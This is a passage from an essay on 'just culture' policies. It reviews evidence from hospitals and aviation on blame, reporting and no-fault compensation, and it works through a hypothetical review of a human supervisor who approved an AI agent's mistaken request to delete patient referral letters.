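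Later surveys found similar results. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) cites a 2021 report covering 191,977 staff at 320 American hospitals. In that report, 49% of staff thought that when they reported an event, managers wrote up the person instead of the problem, and more than 59% worried that their mistakes went into their personnel file. AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* reports that 64% of staff in the 2024 survey said leaders treated staff fairly after mistakes. This apparent improvement is hard to judge because *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (Tyler, Yalden and Fan, 2024) used a newer version of the questionnaire.

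In England's National Health Service (NHS), 729,423 staff answered the 2025 staff survey. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reports that 86% said their organisation encouraged them to report errors and near misses, but 41% could not say that it would treat them fairly if they were involved in one. Both figures had barely changed in four years.

American aviation, which hospitals try to copy, has the same problem. In 2020 the Federal Aviation Administration revised its guidance on airlines' voluntary reporting programmes to follow just culture principles, including automatic acceptance of reports and an end to time limits. Three years later, Norman found that controllers and maintenance staff still saw reporting as punitive. Pilots were better off. After a report, a pilot might get a debriefing or time in a simulator, and the airline or regulator often made a change to fix the problem.

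These surveys do not show that just culture is useless, because attitudes might have been worse without it. An organisation can also adopt the policy formally while its supervisors keep reprimanding people. AHRQ's *Using Just Culture To Improve Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture Results* (2016) presents initiatives that hospitals credit with raising their scores. But hospitals that speak at such events are likely to be the ones whose scores improved.

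In Cairo, Badran and colleagues trained 70 head nurses in just culture and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after the training. The head nurses' knowledge scores rose from 61.0 to 88.5, and the staff nurses became less inclined to keep silent about problems. The study suggests that training the supervisors who first hear about a mistake helps, but it had no comparison group. Staff nurses may also have answered the second questionnaire more favourably because they knew the programme's aim.

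### Effects on reports and harm

In a questionnaire, the Cairo nurses also said that they reported errors more often and more accurately. This was their own account, not a count of reports. Self-reporting was one of the three main ways of finding cases for review at only 25 of the 270 American hospitals, and those 25 were no more likely than the rest to have adopted just culture.

Mersey Care, an NHS mental health and community trust in north-west England with about 8,000 staff, introduced a restorative policy in 2016. Managers stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, replaced investigations of supposed offenders with conversations among everyone involved, and cut the wait for a review after a serious incident from five working days to 72 hours. Kaur and colleagues report that disciplinary and suspension cases in two divisions fell from 66 to 37, while reports of adverse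 events rose by 7% to 18% a year.

The fall in suspensions partly reflects the policy itself, since the trust had decided to suspend fewer people. The rise in reports is more informative, but the figures run from 2014 to 2017, so they include growth from before the policy. Kaur and colleagues assume that the number of incidents stayed about the same, which they could not check. Staff requests for counselling also rose, from an average of 283 a year to 378. The researchers take this as a sign that people felt able to seek help, though it could also mean that more of them needed it.

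The financial estimate is weaker still. Kaur and colleagues found that the trust was spending about £5 million a year less on salaries, legal fees and terminations, and assumed that half of the reduction was due to the new policy. Two of the researchers worked for the trust, most of the interviewees whose roles they list were senior staff, and the study did not compare the trust with another.

Northumbria University later reported that Mersey Care had cut disciplinary investigations by 85% and suspensions by 95%, while its workforce had grown by 135%. If these figures are right, investigations per employee fell by about 94%. The figures come from a university and a trust that jointly run a training course on the method. Even so, it seems clear that a large organisation can stop disciplining people for most incidents and keep functioning.

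Britain's aviation regulator promised not to prosecute people for inadvertent breaches that it learned about only from their reports, except in cases of gross negligence. By 2006 it was receiving more than 10,000 reports a year, of which only about 20 were confidential, according to EUROCONTROL. Many of the reports were compulsory, so the total is weak evidence of willingness to report, and the small number of confidential reports is better evidence of trust.

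Evidence is scarcest on whether just culture reduces harm. Edwards found no link between just culture and hospitals' published quality ratings, and advised hospital leaders to be cautious about the policy. However, only 59 hospitals in the sample had not adopted it, and ratings depend on much besides disciplinary policy, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Neither the Mersey Care study nor the Cairo study measured harm to patients. The fall in serious incidents at British Airways is encouraging, but that evidence also lacks a comparison group.

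None of these studies involved people overseeing AI. If Joan's company introduced just culture in half of its teams six months before the rest, it could compare how many planted faults each half caught and how many problems each reported.

### Who draws the line

Usually, a manager who already knows how badly an error turned out decides whether it was acceptable. EUROCONTROL reprints Alaska Airlines' policy as an example of success. The policy allows discipline for a "series of errors" that shows a general lack of care, counts two errors as a series, and leaves managers to judge what the errors show. An employee might reasonably decide not to report her second mistake, although she has some protection because a supervisor needs the safety division's agreement to reject her report.

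IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, rejects the substitution test in its 2019 guidance, *Just Culture*. It argues that such tests are used to judge individuals, often without regard to their working conditions, and that staff will see them as retribution. It advises controllers "to tell as little as possible" where an organisation focuses on judging people. Tony Licu, EUROCONTROL's head of safety, also complained in its magazine in 2023 that flow diagrams and substitution tests make just culture too complicated.

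The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, whom IFATCA quotes, goes further and argues that people generally do a job the same way whether it turns out well or badly. If managers condemn Joan for skimming on Thursday, they should also condemn her for skimming on all the days when nothing went wrong. This is a good argument against punishing people according to the outcome, but a company that accepts it can still sanction a reviewer who never opens a file, even if nothing has gone wrong.

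Abolishing the test would still leave managers to decide how to respond to sabotage and extreme carelessness, but without agreed criteria. It would be better to change who decides and what they know. Joan's company could describe the case to three reviewers from another office without revealing how it ended, and ask them what they would have done. It could also let Joan appeal. IFATCA wants controllers' representatives to help make disciplinary decisions, as they already do in many organisations.

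### Victims, careless colleagues and prosecutors

A patient who missed treatment may feel that a policy designed to protect Joan offers patients nothing. The company owes patients an explanation, a remedy and some assurance that it has fixed the problem. Punishing Joan provides none of these, and it may make the explanation less honest. But a company that protects its staff still fails to meet its obligations if it ignores the patients.

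Restorative reviews are meant to fill this gap. *Humanizing harm* reports tentative evidence that letting harmed patients tell their story in a process they control can make them feel respected. *Humanising processes after harm part 2* describes how investigations can further harm patients and families, and distinguishes people's need for a remedy from their need for a fair process and for respect. *Restorative initiatives* reports that New Zealand's national policy on adverse events now calls for health services to offer restorative responses. Some victims will still want punishment. If the overseer was reckless, a sanction may be part of what the company owes those victims.

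Blameless reviews can also protect people who are repeatedly careless. If each review covers one incident and never considers anyone's conduct, nobody may notice that the same reviewer approved the last five bad changes. A manager can deal with this outside the review by comparing the reviewer's whole record with those of colleagues who do similar work, since a reviewer who gets the hardest changes will probably approve more bad ones.

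If nobody is blamed, managers may benefit even more than careless reviewers, because whoever let the queue grow to thirty requests a day also escapes blame. Amazon's outage meeting shows how an awkward cause can drop out of a discussion even when nobody is accused. Paradiso cites research in which hospital investigations mostly led to more training and reminders of existing policy, both aimed at front-line staff.

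An investigator can avoid this by asking the same questions about managers' decisions. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, does something similar for the Uber crash in Tempe. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no system for checking whether they were paying attention, and nobody whose job was to manage test safety. Operators could not halt the testing if they had a concern. An investigator who asks whether a comparable driver would have looked away can just as fairly ask whether a comparable manager would have accepted those arrangements.

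A company's policy cannot bind prosecutors. RaDonda Vaught reported her error as her hospital required, and a jury convicted her anyway. Paradiso points out that the hospital's representatives could have explained the faults in its systems to the jury but took no part in her defence. Paradiso recommends that hospitals discuss human error with local prosecutors before an incident, and state in writing what they will do if the authorities charge an employee.

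The state can go further, as Denmark did when it gave legal immunity to most people who report. According to IFATCA, groups of peers in some countries help the authorities judge air traffic controllers' conduct in context, which often keeps cases out of court. Joan's company can promise only what it controls. It can promise not to discipline her for an honest mistake, to pay for her lawyer, and to tell a court about the thirty other requests.

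### Compensation without proof of fault

Injured people often get compensation only if they prove that somebody was at fault. No-fault compensation removes that reason for blaming an overseer. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes New Zealand's scheme, which began in 1974. Patients there cannot sue for damages, but they receive payments if treatment injures them in a way that was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given their health. Claims handlers gather the evidence, and patients can appeal. General taxation and levies on workers fund the scheme.

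Holm and colleagues argue that AI strengthens the case for no-fault schemes. When a doctor follows wrong advice from an AI system, the patient may have to work out whether the fault lies with the doctor, the hospital, the data or the model. A mistake does not prove that the system was defective, since two systems might each be right about 97% of patients but wrong about different ones. Under a no-fault scheme, the patient would have to show only that the outcome was unexpected and harmful.

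One objection to no-fault compensation is that it costs more because more people qualify. New Zealand's spending on medical injuries rose after a 2005 reform removed the need to show medical error. Another objection is that doctors and manufacturers may take less care if nobody can sue them. Holm and colleagues suggest that the fund could recover money from manufacturers whose systems were badly designed, which would give them a reason to correct errors. The Florida evidence also weakens this objection, because the accused emergency doctors showed no clear signs of giving better care. But it doesn't rule out that the threat of a lawsuit might encourage care among doctors who never face one.

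The proposal covers AI that advises clinicians, so it would not apply to an agent that deletes bookings. Joan's company could still use the idea by paying affected patients promptly from an insurance policy, without first establishing who was at fault. Its lawyers would then have less reason to argue about whether Joan was careless. Her boss could still blame her, because compensation schemes do not govern what managers say.

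### Reviewing the 201st request

Suppose Joan's company adopts just culture. A few months later, her colleague Sam is supervising an agent that moves clinics' scanned letters to cheaper storage, and the agent needs his permission for each command. By four o'clock Sam has approved 200 requests, all harmless. The next request is to delete a folder labelled as temporary files, and he approves it in four seconds. The folder contained the only copies of 600 referral letters, which the agent had failed to move, and some patients wait weeks longer to see a specialist.

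The company gives the review to an investigator who does not manage Sam and had no part in setting up the agent. She first establishes what he could see. The prompt showed the folder's name and the agent's label, but not the number of files or whether copies existed. Sam could have found both on another screen, which takes about a minute to open and read, but nothing about this request suggested that he should.

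Next she asks how long Sam had. The company had set aside an hour a day for supervising the agent, although the agent would have waited all night for an answer. With 201 requests, an hour allows about 18 seconds for each. Spending a minute on each would take more than three hours, so the company had in effect decided that Sam would not check most of them.

The investigator checks the logs to find out what Sam's peers approve. Other supervisors approve 98% of requests, usually within five seconds, but this does not show what they would have done with the dangerous one. She asks ten supervisors from another office, who have not heard about the incident, to review a long series of requests on a test system. All are harmless except one near the end, which is a copy of the request Sam approved. Eight of the ten approve it.

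With only ten people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, but even at 44%, approving the request would be common. The result also fits Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers let through a much more obviously dangerous command. Sam passes the substitution test. He also broke no rule, since the company did not require supervisors to check folders, and he had no history of unsafe acts, so his error was blameless and he receives no sanction.

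The table shows how other findings would have changed the result.

| What the investigator might have found | Verdict | Response to Sam |
|---|---|---|
| He skipped a required check that nobody had time to do | The system induced the violation | No sanction |
| He missed a clear warning that nine in ten trained colleagues notice | Possibly negligent | Coaching; a formal warning if he does it again after coaching |
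| He had switched on automatic approval, knowing of a workable rule against it | Possibly reckless | A sanction, unless he had a good reason |
| He knew that the folder held the only copies, and approved the request to finish early | Reckless | A sanction |
| He wanted to destroy the letters | Sabotage | Dismissal, and probably a report to the police |
| He altered the log afterwards to hide his approval | Dishonesty, whatever the verdict on the approval | A sanction |

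The table does not include the number of lost letters. If Sam had switched on automatic approval against the rules but the folder had turned out to be empty, he should face the same sanction.

The investigator then asks who set the permissions. A manager had given the agent permission to delete files from live storage because the project was running late. Company rules required a security review first, and the manager knew this but skipped it, so on these facts the manager has more to explain than Sam does. If the review takes a day and other managers routinely request one, skipping it was possibly reckless and could justify a sanction. If it takes three weeks and most managers skip it, the company should fix the review before it punishes anyone for avoiding it.

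Based on the answers, the company takes away the agent's permission to delete live files and keeps anything the agent removes for thirty days. Software checks that every file has a copy before the agent can ask to delete the original. Sam's successors approve one plan for each clinic, which shows the number of files, instead of hundreds of separate commands. Each change has a named owner and a deadline, and the investigator later plants a few unsafe deletions to test whether the changes stop them.

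Staff at the clinic call the patients whose letters disappeared, explain what happened, and arrange urgent appointments for those who need them. The investigator tells Sam in writing that his case is closed and, with his agreement, sends the findings to the other supervisors. One of them replies that she nearly approved a similar request in March and had not told anyone.
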